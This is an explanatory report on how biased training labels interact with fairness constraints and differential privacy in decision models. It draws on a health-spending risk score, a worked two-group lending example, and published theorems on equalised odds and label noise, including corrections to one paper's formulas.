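# Biased labels, fairness constraints and private training: how protecting privacy can amplify discrimination

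## Biased labels, unfairness and leakage: the terms and an example

Banks, employers, hospitals and police forces use statistical models to decide, or help decide, who gets a loan, a job interview, extra medical care or closer surveillance. Developers fit such a model to past cases, each with a label, such as whether a borrower repaid. The model then predicts the label of a new case. If the past labels are wrong more often for one group of people than for another, the model can treat that group badly even if nobody intends it.

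Fairness constraints are mathematical conditions on a model's decisions, meant to stop discrimination between groups. Differential privacy is a condition on the training procedure, meant to stop the finished model from revealing its training data. Both are usually applied without correcting errors in the labels, and either can reduce or worsen the resulting harm, depending on the pattern of errors.

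### How labels go wrong

*SoK* (Yao and Juarez, 2025), a survey of unfairness in private training, describes the standard method, supervised learning. A developer collects records, each with features x (such as income, age and past claims) and a label y. A loss function measures how far each prediction is from the label, and an optimisation algorithm searches for the model parameters that give the smallest average loss over the records. The procedure uses no information from outside these records, so if the labels contain a systematic error, the model can reduce its loss by reproducing that error more closely.

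It therefore helps to distinguish the true label from the recorded label. The true label, Y, is the fact on which the decision should rest, such as whether a person would repay. Usually nobody observes it. The recorded label, Ỹ, is the entry in the data. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) uses "label bias" for any case where the data measure the outcome of interest with error. This report uses the term more narrowly, for errors in recorded labels that are more frequent for one group than for another. Errors that are equally frequent in all groups also make it harder for a model to learn, but they do not single out one group.

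Labels can be biased because they record past decisions. A company that wants to predict who will do well in a job may train on supervisors' ratings, and if the supervisors underrated women, the ratings reflect the supervisors' opinions as much as the women's work. Labels can also be biased because they are proxies, which are easily measured quantities that stand in for ones that are hard to measure. For example, arrests in police data stand in for offending but also depend on where officers patrol, and medical spending in insurance data stands in for illness but also depends on access to care.

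Some injustices in a data set are not label bias in this sense. If someone loses a job through discrimination and then defaults on a loan, the label recording the default is correct. A lender might still have reasons to care about the cause, but comparing Y with Ỹ will not reveal it.

### A health score that predicted spending

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial risk score that US health systems use to pick patients for "high-risk care management", programmes that give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The researchers had the algorithm's inputs, outputs and training label, as well as separate data on what the label was supposed to measure. By industry estimates, tools of this kind are applied to roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. At the academic hospital in the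 study, a score above the 97th percentile automatically identified a patient for the programme. A score above the 55th percentile sent the case to the patient's own doctor, who could consider enrolment. The main sample covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015.

The programme is meant to help people with great health needs, so the true label is health need. The developer had instead trained the score to predict a patient's total medical costs in the following year. Race was not an input.

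At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had on average 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory values and vital signs also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. To estimate the effect on enrolment in the programme, the researchers ran a simulation. They repeatedly replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those who would be automatically enrolled rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

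The score predicted its own label, cost, about equally well for Black and White patients, so auditing it against that label would have revealed very little wrong. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995; in the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The problem was using cost to measure illness. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients generated $1,801 less spending a year than White patients, or $1,144 less with the specific illnesses held constant. Even a perfect predictor of cost would therefore have been a biased predictor of need. Because everyone in the sample had insurance, Obermeyer and colleagues look for the cause of the spending gap in other barriers, such as transport, work and childcare, and in relations between doctors and Black patients, including long-standing distrust.

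The doctors involved corrected only a little of this bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been selected at random, and 26.9% if those with the worst predicted health among them had been selected.

Changing the label did much more. The researchers trained three new models on the same hospital's data, varying only the label, and looked at the patients each model placed in the top 3% of risk. Black patients made up 14.1% of this group in the model for total cost, 21.0% in the model for avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays), and 26.7% in the model for active chronic conditions. The models differed far less in predictive performance. The top group in the total-cost model accounted for 16.5% of all spending, compared with 12.1% in the chronic-conditions model. The manufacturer then repeated the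 analysis on 3,695,943 of its own patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. A new label that combined health with cost cut that excess by 84%, to 7,758.

This is strong evidence that the label caused most of the disparity, since the repair did not change the inputs or the training process. The better label is still imperfect, because a diagnosis usually requires a visit to a doctor, and the Black patients in the sample made fewer outpatient visits than the White patients (4.3 a year against 4.9). If their illnesses went unrecorded more often, the real gap in health was wider than the measured one. The repair also required health records, and a lender has no comparable records of how rejected applicants would have repaid.

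### Flip rates and three fairness criteria

Spending and illness come in amounts. Most of the theory deals with a simpler case in which both labels are yes or no, coded 1 and 0, and the errors are then easy to count. The flip rate, e, is the share of people with a given true label, in a given group, whose recorded label is wrong:

e = Pr[Ỹ ≠ Y | Y = y, group]

Each group has two flip rates, one for people who are truly positive and one for people who are truly negative. Label bias means these rates differ between groups.

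Write Ŷ = 1 for a positive decision, such as granting a loan. Three criteria for comparing groups A and B recur throughout the literature, and Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, set them side by side. Demographic parity means equal rates of positive decisions:

Pr[Ŷ = 1 | A] = Pr[Ŷ = 1 | B]

Equal opportunity means equal true positive rates. Among people who would repay, the same share gets the loan in each group:

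Pr[Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A] = Pr[Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, B]

Equalised odds also requires the false positive rate to be equal across groups. Here, that rate is the share of people who get the loan among those who would not repay it.

Hardt and colleagues proposed equal opportunity and equalised odds because they thought demographic parity was seriously flawed. A lender can satisfy demographic parity by choosing borrowers carefully in one group and at random in the other, as long as it approves the same percentage of each. Demographic parity also rules out a perfect predictor if the groups truly differ in how often they repay. The other two criteria always allow one, because a decision that always equals Y has a true positive rate of 1 and a false positive rate of 0 in every group.

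Their case study estimated how much profit each criterion would cost a lender, using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 and a default on any account as the outcome. A lender bound by equal opportunity kept 92.8% of the greatest possible profit, one bound by equalised odds 80.2%, and one bound by demographic parity 69.8%. A single cut-off for everyone kept 99.3%, but under it Black applicants who would not default qualified much less often than White ones.

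Equal opportunity and equalised odds are defined using the true label Y, but an organisation that wants to check or enforce them usually has only Ỹ. The formula for demographic parity contains no label, so wrong labels cannot distort its measurement. Hardt and colleagues advise users to choose reliable target variables and warn that the measurement of the target may itself be biased. The only remedy they offer for such bias is scrutiny by people who know the field.

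### Differential privacy and leakage

Leakage occurs when a trained model reveals facts about the people in its training data. It takes two main forms. In membership inference, an attacker who already has a person's record works out whether it was in the training set. If the model was trained on patients of an HIV clinic, this reveals the person's diagnosis. In attribute inference, the attacker knows part of a record and uses the model to infer a missing attribute, such as a genetic marker or the person's ethnicity. OpenDP's *cs208 annotated bibliography*, a course reading list, cites Shokri and colleagues (2017) for membership attacks on commercial machine-learning services and Fredrikson and colleagues (2014) for attribute inference.

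Differential privacy limits leakage by limiting how much any one record can matter. Dwork (2011), in *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, states the definition as follows. Take two data sets D and D′ that are identical except that one of them contains one additional row, the record of a single person. A randomised procedure K satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

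Pr[K(D) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[K(D′) ∈ S]

The probabilities come from random noise that the procedure adds on purpose. In machine learning, K is the whole training run and its output is the model. So the inequality means that training is almost as likely to produce any given model without your record as with it, and it sets a numerical limit on how much the two probabilities can differ.

That number is ε, the privacy budget. A smaller ε gives more privacy but usually less accurate results. The two probabilities can differ by a factor of at most 1.11 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1, and almost 3,000 at ε = 8. The privacy budget also limits membership inference. Suppose an attacker knows every other record and thinks there is a 50% chance that yours was in the data. After studying the model, the attacker can be at most 52.5% sure that it was if ε = 0.1, 73% sure if ε = 1, and 99.97% sure if ε = 8.

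Most private training uses a slightly weaker version that adds a small constant, δ, to the right-hand side of the inequality. Yao and Juarez describe δ as the probability that the ε guarantee fails. Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025) argue in *(ε, δ) Considered Harmful* that the usual way of reporting privacy guarantees in machine learning is incomplete and potentially misleading, and makes different systems hard to compare. Two models with the same stated ε may therefore protect people to different degrees. Large technology companies and the Census Bureau have still deployed the method successfully, according to the US standards agency NIST.

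Differential privacy does not protect people from harms caused by what a study finds about a population, and this limit matters more here than the choice of ε. Dwork gives the example of Mary, a smoker whose insurance premiums rise after a study finds that smoking causes cancer. The finding harms Mary, but it would have been the same without her record. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2013) treats this as the point of the definition, which is that an analyst should learn useful things about a population but nothing in particular about any one member.

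The same reasoning separates attribute inference based on a person's own record from inference based on patterns in the population. In *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues argue that BISG, a method that predicts a person's ethnicity from surname and neighbourhood, compromises nobody's privacy because it relies on a statistical relationship in the population. A person whose ethnicity is guessed correctly may still object, but the argument accurately describes what differential privacy guarantees. It limits what an attacker can learn from your own record, but not what the attacker can learn from a pattern that thousands of other records share.

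Label bias is a pattern across many people's records. If supervisors underrated one woman, only her record contains the error, and private training will largely hide it along with everything else about her. If they underrated women in general, the error is in hundreds of records, and no single record makes much difference. Differential privacy doesn't stop the model from learning this kind of error, just as it doesn't stop a model from learning that smoking is linked to cancer.

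### The two-group example

The following example uses a small, invented data set with round numbers, so the effects are easy to calculate exactly. Groups A and B each have 100 members, of whom 50 are qualified for a loan (Y = 1) and 50 are not (Y = 0). One feature, x, equals 1 for every qualified person and 0 for everyone else. The labels in group A are accurate, but in group B, 15 of the 50 qualified people are labeled unqualified.

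| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified people (Y = 1, x = 1) | 50 | 50 |
| Unqualified people (Y = 0, x = 0) | 50 | 50 |
| Qualified people with a wrong label | 0 | 15 |
| Unqualified people with a wrong label | 0 | 0 |
| Flip rate among the qualified | 0 | 0.3 |
| Flip rate among the unqualified | 0 | 0 |
| Recorded positives (Ỹ = 1) | 50 | 35 |

So the recorded rate of qualification is 50% in A and 35% in B, while the true rate is 50% in both. Some methods describe the same errors relative to the recorded labels, using two contamination rates for each group. The rate α is the share of recorded positives who are truly negative, and β is the share of recorded negatives who are truly positive. In group B, α is 0 because all 35 recorded positives are qualified, and β is 15 out of 65, or 0.23.

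The rule "approve if x = 1" makes no mistakes on the true labels, so it satisfies equal opportunity and equalised odds. It also satisfies demographic parity, because it approves half of each group. Ordinary training would find this rule. Even in group B, 35 of the 50 people with x = 1 have a positive recorded label, so a model that minimises errors on the recorded labels will still approve all 50.

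With yes-or-no decisions, the unprotected model in this example is right about everyone despite the biased labels, so if adding a protection makes it treat people worse, the protection is the cause. In the health-spending case, by contrast, the biased label caused harm on its own. It could do so here too if the lender used probabilities. A model with access to both x and group membership would put the chance of repayment at 100% for qualified people in A and 70% for those in B, and a lender with a cut-off of 80% would then reject every qualified member of B.

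Differential privacy does not hide the 15 errors. Suppose the lender publishes the number of recorded positives in group B with ε = 1, using the Laplace mechanism, a standard way of adding random noise to a count. The noise shifts the count by 1 on average, and the chance that it shifts it by 15 or more is about three in ten million. The published figure will be close to the recorded 35 rather than the true 50. The definition of differential privacy also allows the output to differ greatly between the biased and corrected data. Correcting 15 labels means deleting 15 rows and adding 15 new ones, and each of these 30 changes can alter the probability of a given output by a factor of up to exp(ε). Together, they can alter it by a factor of up to about 20 at ε = 0.1 and about ten trillion at ε = 1.

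*Differential Privacy and Fairness in Decisions and Learning Tasks* (Fioretto, Tran and colleagues, 2022) found that some researchers see privacy and fairness as compatible goals, while others see them as conflicting. Slides presenting NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* list systemic bias among the hazards of differential privacy, because noise affects small groups more. That concern arises even when every label is correct. For labels like group B's, the further questions are what happens to qualified people in B when a lender enforces a fairness constraint on the recorded labels, and what happens to them when the lender trains the model privately.

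## How a fairness constraint can create unfairness from biased labels

The lender in the two-group example starts by approving everyone with x = 1, a rule that makes no mistakes. Suppose a regulator asks the lender to show that this rule satisfies equalised odds. It has no true labels, so it checks the rule against the recorded ones.

Group A's labels are accurate, so the perfect rule has a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of 0% there. In group B, the rule approves all 35 recorded positives, so its true positive rate is also 100%. But it also approves 15 of the 65 recorded negatives, because those 15 people are qualified but mislabelled. Measured against the recorded labels, its false positive rate in B is 15/65, or 23%. The rule therefore fails equalised odds, and it appears too generous to B, the group that the labels underrate.

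### Repairing a rule that was not broken

To pass the check, the lender has to make the two false positive rates equal. It can't reject only the 15 people, because they look exactly like the other 35 qualified members of B. If it rejects some people with x = 1 in B, the recorded true positive rate in B falls, and it must then reject qualified people in A to match. The solution that agrees with the most recorded labels keeps the decisions in B unchanged and approves a random 23% of A's unqualified members, about 11.5 of the 50.

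| | A, before | B, before | A, after | B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded true positive rate | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Recorded false positive rate | 0% | 23% | 23% | 23% |
| True false positive rate | 0% | 0% | 23% | 0% |
| Approval rate | 50% | 50% | 61.5% | 50% |

An unqualified applicant now has almost a one-in-four chance of a loan in A and no chance in B. The constraint created this 23-point gap, which disadvantages B, the group with the biased labels. Nobody in B loses a loan as long as the lender can lend to everyone it approves. If it had only 100 loans to give, the extra approvals in A would force it to refuse some qualified applicants.

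This repair deliberately treats A and B differently. *Noise-tolerant fair classification* (Lamy, Zhong and colleagues, 2019) describes a ban on using group membership in the decision itself as a common legal restriction. Under such a ban, the lender can choose only the approval chance p for people with x = 1 and the approval chance q for people with x = 0. The recorded false positive rate is q in A and (15p + 50q)/65 in B, and these are equal only if p = q. Qualified and unqualified people must then have the same chance of a loan, so the feature becomes useless. Among the rules with p = q, the one that best fits the recorded labels rejects all 200 applicants.

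A similar collapse occurs when the noise is in the evidence a decision-maker sees rather than in the training labels. *Beyond Blackwell* (van Rooyen, 2026) compares a signal that is equally noisy for two groups with one that is perfect for one group and twice as noisy for the other. Both signals have the same average noise, but equalised odds permits only rules that ignore the uneven signal.

The other two criteria, equal opportunity and demographic parity, do no harm in the example. The perfect rule already satisfies both on the recorded labels, so the lender does not need to change it.

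### How recorded rates relate to true ones

Whether a fairness criterion creates unfairness depends on the kind of error in the labels. A short derivation shows how, assuming that errors do not depend on features among people in the same group with the same true label. For example, qualified people in B who are labeled wrongly must not differ in their features from those who are labeled correctly.

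Take a single group. Its recorded positives are a mixture, in which a share 1 − α is truly positive and a share α is truly negative. By the assumption, the rule approves the truly positive ones at the group's true positive rate (TPR) and the truly negative ones at its false positive rate (FPR). The recorded negatives are a mixture too, with a share β of truly positive people. So

recorded TPR = (1 − α) × TPR + α × FPR

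recorded FPR = β × TPR + (1 − β) × FPR

Lamy and colleagues use the same mixture model for a different problem, data in which group membership is noisy. Subtracting the second line from the first gives

recorded TPR − recorded FPR = (1 − α − β) × (TPR − FPR)

Wrong labels therefore make a useful rule look less useful than it is. If α + β reaches 1, the recorded labels carry no information about the true ones. Below that point the two equations have a unique solution. Write t for the recorded true positive rate and u for the recorded false positive rate:

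TPR = t + α(t − u)/(1 − α − β)

FPR = u − β(t − u)/(1 − α − β)

Now suppose the lender enforces equalised odds on the recorded labels, so that t and u are the same in both groups. The gaps that remain on the true labels are

TPR in A − TPR in B = (t − u) × [α/(1 − α − β) in A − α/(1 − α − β) in B]

FPR in A − FPR in B = (t − u) × [β/(1 − α − β) in B − β/(1 − α − β) in A]

In the two-group example, α is 0 in both groups, so the true positive rates stay equal. The term with β is 0 in A and 0.3 in B, and t − u is 1 − 0.23 = 0.77. Multiplying 0.3 by 0.77 gives about 0.23, which is the 23 points in the table.

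Each gap is a product, so it grows with both the difference in contamination and t − u, which measures how well the rule separates recorded positives from recorded negatives. A rule that ignores the data has t = u and therefore no gap. At a given level of contamination, a rule that fits the recorded labels better has a larger true violation, even though it passes the audit on those labels.

Even if labels are wrong equally often in two groups, the share of recorded positives that are wrong, α, can differ. Suppose 50 of 100 people in one group are qualified and 20 of 100 in another, and 20% of all labels are wrong in both. The first group has 50 recorded positives, of which 10 are wrong, so α = 0.2. The second has 32 recorded positives, of which 16 are wrong, so α = 0.5. If a lender equalises the recorded rates by accepting t = 50% of recorded positives and u = 20% of recorded negatives in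 each group, the actual true positive rate is 60% in the first group and 84% in the second.

### Harm to the group with accurate labels

*Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (Wang, Liu and Levy, 2021) gives the best-known warning about this problem. Its Theorem 1 applies to two groups that are identical except that one has accurate labels and the other has labels flipped at the same rate for positives and negatives. If a single rule for both groups has equal true positive rates measured on the recorded labels, it must be uninformative, approving truly positive and truly negative people equally often.

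The theorem follows from the relation above. Because the groups are identical and share a rule, they have the same TPR and the same FPR. The recorded true positive rate is TPR in the accurately labelled group and (1 − α) × TPR + α × FPR in the other. These are equal only if α × (TPR − FPR) = 0, so any α above zero forces TPR to equal FPR. The effect is less drastic in practice because developers usually allow some tolerance. If they accept a recorded gap of 2 percentage points, an α of 0.3 limits TPR − FPR to about 7 points, which makes the rule close to useless, but an α of 0.02 imposes no limit at all.

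A small table in the paper illustrates the harm. Half the people in each group are truly positive, and 70% of the true negatives in B are labeled positive. The constrained rule approves half of everyone, with a recorded true positive rate of 50% in both groups, and accuracy in A falls from 100% to 50%. Wang and colleagues mistakenly call this the best rule that satisfies the constraint. Approving everyone also satisfies it and disagrees with 110 of the 500 recorded labels, compared with 250 for their rule. Accuracy in A is 50% under either rule, so the example still shows the harm. However, it depends on using one rule for both groups. A decision-maker who could use group membership could satisfy the constraint by keeping the perfect rule in A and approving everyone in B.

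To test for the effect in real data, the researchers used the Adult data set, which contains 1994 census records labeled by whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. They flipped 30% of the women's labels at random and left the men's unchanged. Then they trained one model without a fairness constraint and another required to have equal true positive rates for women and men.

| | Women, no constraint | Women, constraint | Men, no constraint | Men, constraint |
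|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.6% | 88.3% | 80.4% | 73.0% |
| Low earners classified correctly | 97% | 96% | 92% | 98% |
| High earners classified correctly | 47% | 22% | 53% | 16% |

The lower rows treat "positive" as meaning a low income, because the paper's rates match its accuracies only on that reading. The men lost the most accuracy, although all their labels were correct. The women's accuracy fell less, but the rates imply that about 89% of them were low earners, so the constrained model was slightly less accurate on women than a model that labels every woman a low earner.

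This comparison isolates the constraint's effect well because both models learned from the same flipped labels. However, the flips are artificial, and men and women in the data are not identical groups, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply. Wang and colleagues also ran a larger set of experiments on five data sets. They flipped many labels, at different rates in each group, and enforced equalised odds on the flipped labels. Measured on the original labels, the largest gap between groups on Adult was 8.4 points, compared with 0.5 when the constrained model was trained on the original labels. On a law school data set, it was 2.7 points compared with 0.6. These figures combine the harm from the labels with the harm from the constraint, because the comparison leaves out an unconstrained model trained on the flipped labels.

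### An error in the published formula

The second small table in the paper shows a rule that looks fair on the recorded labels but is unfair on the true ones. Group A has 400 people and accurate labels. Group B has 600 people, and a quarter of its labels are wrong. On the recorded labels, the constrained rule has a true positive rate of 50% in both groups. On the true labels, it approves 100 of the 200 positives in A and 200 of the 300 in B, so the rates are 50% and 67%. The distortion can favour either group, and here it favours the one with worse labels.

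The paper's Lemma 1, which should recover true rates from recorded ones, does not reproduce these counts. It gives the true positive rate as

TPR = (1 − e) × recorded TPR + e × recorded FPR

where e is the flip rate among the truly positive. In group B, the recorded rates are 0.5 and 0.167 and e is 0.25, so the lemma yields 0.417. The counts give 200/300 = 0.667. The inverted relation from the previous part, with α = β = 0.25, also gives 0.667.

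The proof's mistake is to treat the decision as independent of the true label once the recorded label is known, on the grounds that the model learned only from recorded labels. But the model also uses features, which contain information about the true label that the recorded label lacks. In the two-group example, a member of B with a negative recorded label gets a loan exactly when they are truly qualified. Wang and colleagues also assume that errors don't depend on features. That assumption implies the reverse independence, that the decision is independent of the recorded label once the true label is known. A year earlier, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, had derived the relation in the correct direction for errors that affect only people whose true label is positive.

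Theorem 1 holds, as the short proof above shows, but Theorem 3 has the wrong coefficient. It gives the true gap under equalised odds as t − u times the difference in flip rates, when t − u should be multiplied by the difference in the contamination terms. In the two-group example, Theorem 3 predicts a gap of 23 points in true positive rates and none in false positive rates, but the 23-point gap is actually in false positive rates. A lender relying on the theorem would check whether qualified people in B were losing loans and would miss the unqualified people in A who were gaining them. The paper's Theorem 2, that equalised odds is safe when flip rates are the same in all groups, also fails unless the groups have equal shares of true positives. The example with 50 and 20 qualified people is a counterexample.

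The general warning still holds: equalised odds on recorded labels can hide a violation on the true ones, and enforcing it can create one.

### Which criteria survive which errors

In *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, Liao and Naghizadeh (2022) compare the criteria using a model of a firm that sees a score for each applicant and sets a cut-off for each group. The firm gains from every qualified person it accepts and loses from every unqualified one. It chooses its cut-offs on biased data, subject to one fairness criterion at a time, and the researchers examine whether that criterion still holds on the true labels.

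| Error in the labels | Demographic parity | Equal true positive rates | Equal false positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified people in the disadvantaged group recorded as unqualified | holds | holds | fails |
| Unqualified people in the advantaged group recorded as qualified | holds | fails in general | holds |

Equalised odds combines the last two columns, so it generally fails under either kind of error. The pattern follows from the relation between recorded and true rates. When errors affect only qualified people, the recorded positives are all genuine, so α is 0 and the recorded true positive rate is correct. When errors affect only unqualified people, β is 0 and the recorded false positive rate is correct. Demographic parity uses no labels.

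A variant of the two-group example shows why the lower row matters. In this variant, B's labels are accurate, but 15 of A's 50 unqualified people have positive labels. The perfect rule then approves only 50 of A's 65 recorded positives, or 77%, against 100% in B, so it seems to favour B. To satisfy equal opportunity with the fewest recorded errors, the lender must reject 23% of the qualified people in B. The constraint did no harm in the original example, where the labels underrated B rather than overrating A.

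Both errors make group A look better relative to group B, so a lender can't tell from a recorded gap in repayment which one caused it. To choose between the criteria based on robustness, the lender would have to know which group's labels are wrong.

Experiments on real data mostly agree with the theory. In the Adult data set, Liao and Naghizadeh flipped a growing share of low-income men's labels and fitted a line to the increase in each constraint's violation. The slope was 0.544 for equal opportunity and 0.001 for demographic parity. But on a German credit data set, the slope for equal opportunity under the corresponding errors was only 0.007. The researchers attribute this to the small number of unqualified people in the advantaged group and to true positive rates that were already close to 1, with little room to rise.

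People can also be worse off even when a criterion holds on the true labels. If the labels underrate qualified people in B, the firm thinks lending to B is riskier than it is. Without a constraint, it raises the cut-off only for B. A constraint ties the two cut-offs together, so both rise and qualified people in A lose loans too. In an experiment based on American credit scores, the cut-offs rose more under demographic parity than under equal opportunity. This does not make the unconstrained firm preferable, because when a default cost ten times what a repaid loan earned, even fairly low rates of label error led it to exclude Black applicants entirely. Every constraint prevented this exclusion.

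Fairness criteria are less robust to errors in the features. If everyone in the disadvantaged group is scored too low, the firm misjudges how many people will pass a given cut-off, so no criterion is generally robust, not even demographic parity. Equal true positive rates remain robust if the score distribution of qualified people is still correct, and equal false positive rates remain robust if the distribution for unqualified people is still correct.

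### When errors depend on features

The relation between recorded and true rates, and therefore the table above, assumes that label errors are unrelated to features. This assumption is often doubtful. For example, police may be more likely to catch reoffenders who live in heavily patrolled areas, and a model may use features that correlate with where people live.

Fogliato and colleagues drop the assumption and calculate how much the true labels could differ from the recorded ones. Their main case is COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. The recorded label is rearrest and the true label is reoffence. To keep the analysis simple, they treat the labels of Black defendants as correct and suppose that some white reoffenders were never caught. If these hidden reoffenders make up 12% of white defendants, the two groups reoffend at the same rate.

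Among other measures, Fogliato and colleagues examine the probability that the score ranks a random reoffender above a random non-reoffender, where 50% is no better than chance. For white defendants, the recorded figure is about 69%. With 12% hidden reoffenders, the true figure could be from 51% to 84%, depending on whether the hidden reoffenders have low or high scores. With 5%, the range is 63% to 76%. They consider the extremes unlikely but cannot rule them out from the data alone. For most ways of distributing the 12%, the true gaps in error rates between Black and white defendants are larger than the recorded ones.

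The same study contains evidence in favour of constraints. Two methods that enforce equal opportunity on the recorded labels could have equal true error rates under some patterns of hidden reoffending, once the hidden share passed 8%. No pattern with a hidden share of up to 20% could equalise the rates for an unconstrained model or for the COMPAS score with a higher cut-off. The researchers conclude that the constrained methods do better under label noise. This is reasonable, but the result shows only that parity was possible, and the actual pattern is unknown. The label errors here also affect only people who did reoffend, and equal opportunity is the safer choice for errors of that kind.

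A lender might hope to compensate by enforcing a stricter limit than it needs. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) studies this for decision-makers who see outcomes only for the people they accept and use a model to fill in the rest. It proves sufficient conditions for keeping the true disparity below a chosen limit. These require the observed disparity to stay below half that limit, but they also depend on the model's errors among rejected people, whose outcomes nobody sees. Without information about those errors, the lender can't guarantee that its stricter limit is strict enough.

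### Why more data can make it worse

Developers often respond to a gap between groups by collecting more data. This can help if the gap comes from having too few examples of one group, but when the labels are biased, more data gives the model more biased examples to learn from.

*More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky, 2022) tests this with active learning, in which an algorithm repeatedly chooses which cases people should label next. The paper compares five selection strategies, three of them designed to reduce disparities. The algorithms receive only biased labels, but the paper evaluates each model against both the biased labels and a better set.

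Their first experiment uses the Adult data, in which about a third of the men but only about a tenth of the women have high incomes. The researchers treat this difference as bias and create "true" labels by relabelling randomly chosen women as high earners until the shares match. A strategy called fair active learning starts with 10 labelled people and adds one at a time, up to 200, favouring those whose labels should reduce both the model's uncertainty and the recorded gap in true positive rates. On the recorded labels, the model is at first more accurate for women than for men, and the difference shrinks as more people are added. On the constructed true labels, it is less accurate for women, and the difference grows. Similarly, the recorded gap in true positive rates narrows until about 80 people have labels, while the true gap keeps widening.

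The second experiment uses real disagreements between people about 1,471 Twitter posts, each judged for offensive language by about 10 crowd workers. For every post, Li and colleagues use the judgement of the worker most biased against African American English as the recorded label. They use an earlier majority vote, by people told to consider context, as the true label. As the amount of data grows, the difference in accuracy between dialects approaches zero when measured with the recorded labels but increases when measured with the true labels, to the disadvantage of posts in African American English.

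Both experiments were designed to make the problem visible. The first uses invented true labels, and the second uses the most biased worker's label for each post, which the researchers call a worst case. The experiments show that the recorded and true gaps can move in opposite directions, but not how often they do. This could plausibly happen in other cases too, because a model trained on more data usually fits the recorded labels better, including their systematic errors.

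The recorded labels also misidentified the disadvantaged group in both experiments. This is a particular problem for adaptive sampling, one of the strategies tested, which collects more labels from the group with the lower recorded accuracy. On Adult that group was men, so adaptive sampling would have collected more labels from the better-off group, although it was meant to help the worse-off one.

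## When constraints or corrections recover the right classifier

In the two-group example, enforcing equal opportunity changed nothing because the lender's rule was already right. When more of group B's labels are wrong, the lender can end up with a bad rule that the same constraint would correct.

Suppose 30 of the 50 qualified people in B have a negative recorded label, instead of 15. Among the people in B with x = 1, there are now 30 recorded negatives and 20 recorded positives. A lender that minimises errors on the recorded labels will reject everyone in B, because this causes 20 recorded errors, while the correct rule of approving everyone with x = 1 causes 30. Under equal opportunity, a lender that rejects every recorded positive in B must do the same in A. Because the labels in A are accurate, this adds 50 errors and brings the total to 70. Approving everyone with x = 1 satisfies the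 constraint and causes only 30 errors, so the constrained lender uses the correct rule in both groups.

### Blum and Stangl's theorem

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, prove when fairness constraints or corrections recover h\*, the classifier with the fewest errors on the true labels. Even h\* makes some errors, because the features don't fully determine the outcome. Each person's true label differs from the prediction of h\* with probability η, which is below one half.

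Two kinds of damage then affect group B, which makes up a share r of the population. In under-representation bias, records go missing. A truly positive record stays in the data with probability k₁ and a truly negative one with probability k₀. In labelling bias, each remaining truly positive record gets a negative label with probability e, the flip rate. The theorem needs several assumptions:

- h\* approves the same share of each group, and η is the same in both, so the groups have equal true rates of positives.
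- The errors of h\* are spread evenly, whatever a person's features.
- Whether a record goes missing or gets a wrong label depends only on group and true label.
- Group A's data are complete and accurate.
- The lender may use a different rule for each group.
- The lender has unlimited data and can find the rule with the fewest recorded errors among all those that satisfy equal opportunity on the recorded labels.

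Under these assumptions, the rule the lender finds is h\* if two inequalities hold:

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2e)k₁ − ηk₀] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)k₀ − η(1 − 2e)k₁] > 0

The first inequality ensures that h\* has fewer recorded errors than rejecting everyone, and the second ensures that it has fewer than approving everyone. With 30 wrong labels in the example, r = 0.5, η = 0, e = 0.6 and no records are missing, so the left-hand sides are 0.4 and 1. If B is at most a quarter of the population and η is below one third, both inequalities hold for any flip rate short of 100% and any pattern of missing records that the model allows.

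The proof first shows that h\* satisfies equal opportunity on the biased data. Missing records and flipped labels remove B's positives at the same rate regardless of their features, so the remaining positives are a random sample of the original ones, and h\* approves the same share of both.

Next, take any other pair of rules that passes the check. Within a group, a rule can differ from h\* by rejecting people whom h\* approves, by approving people whom h\* rejects, or both. If it does both, the lender can undo some of each while keeping the true positive rate fixed, and this always lowers the number of recorded errors. Repeating this leaves only one kind of difference in each group, and equal opportunity requires it to be the same kind and the same size in both. The recorded error then changes linearly with the size of the difference, so it is lowest at one of the extremes. These are h\*,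 rejecting everybody and approving everybody, and the two inequalities rule out the last two.

### Where the theorem breaks

The first inequality can fail when B is the larger group. Suppose A has 50 members and B has 150, half of each group is qualified, and 60 of B's 75 qualified members are wrongly labeled unqualified. The correct rule then produces 60 recorded errors, while rejecting all 200 people produces only 40. The constrained lender therefore rejects everyone, whereas without the constraint it would reject everyone in B but still approve the 25 qualified people in A.

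Equal true rates are also essential unless h\* is perfect. If h\* approves 50% of A and 20% of B, and η is 10%, its true positive rates are 90% and 69%. The constraint therefore excludes h\*, which violates equal opportunity even on perfect labels. Blum and Stangl acknowledge that equal rates may be unrealistic in some settings. They defend the assumption for others, such as crimes that two groups commit about equally often but for which police arrest one group far more.

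The proof's first step fails if label errors depend on features, because the recorded positives are then no longer a random sample of the true ones.

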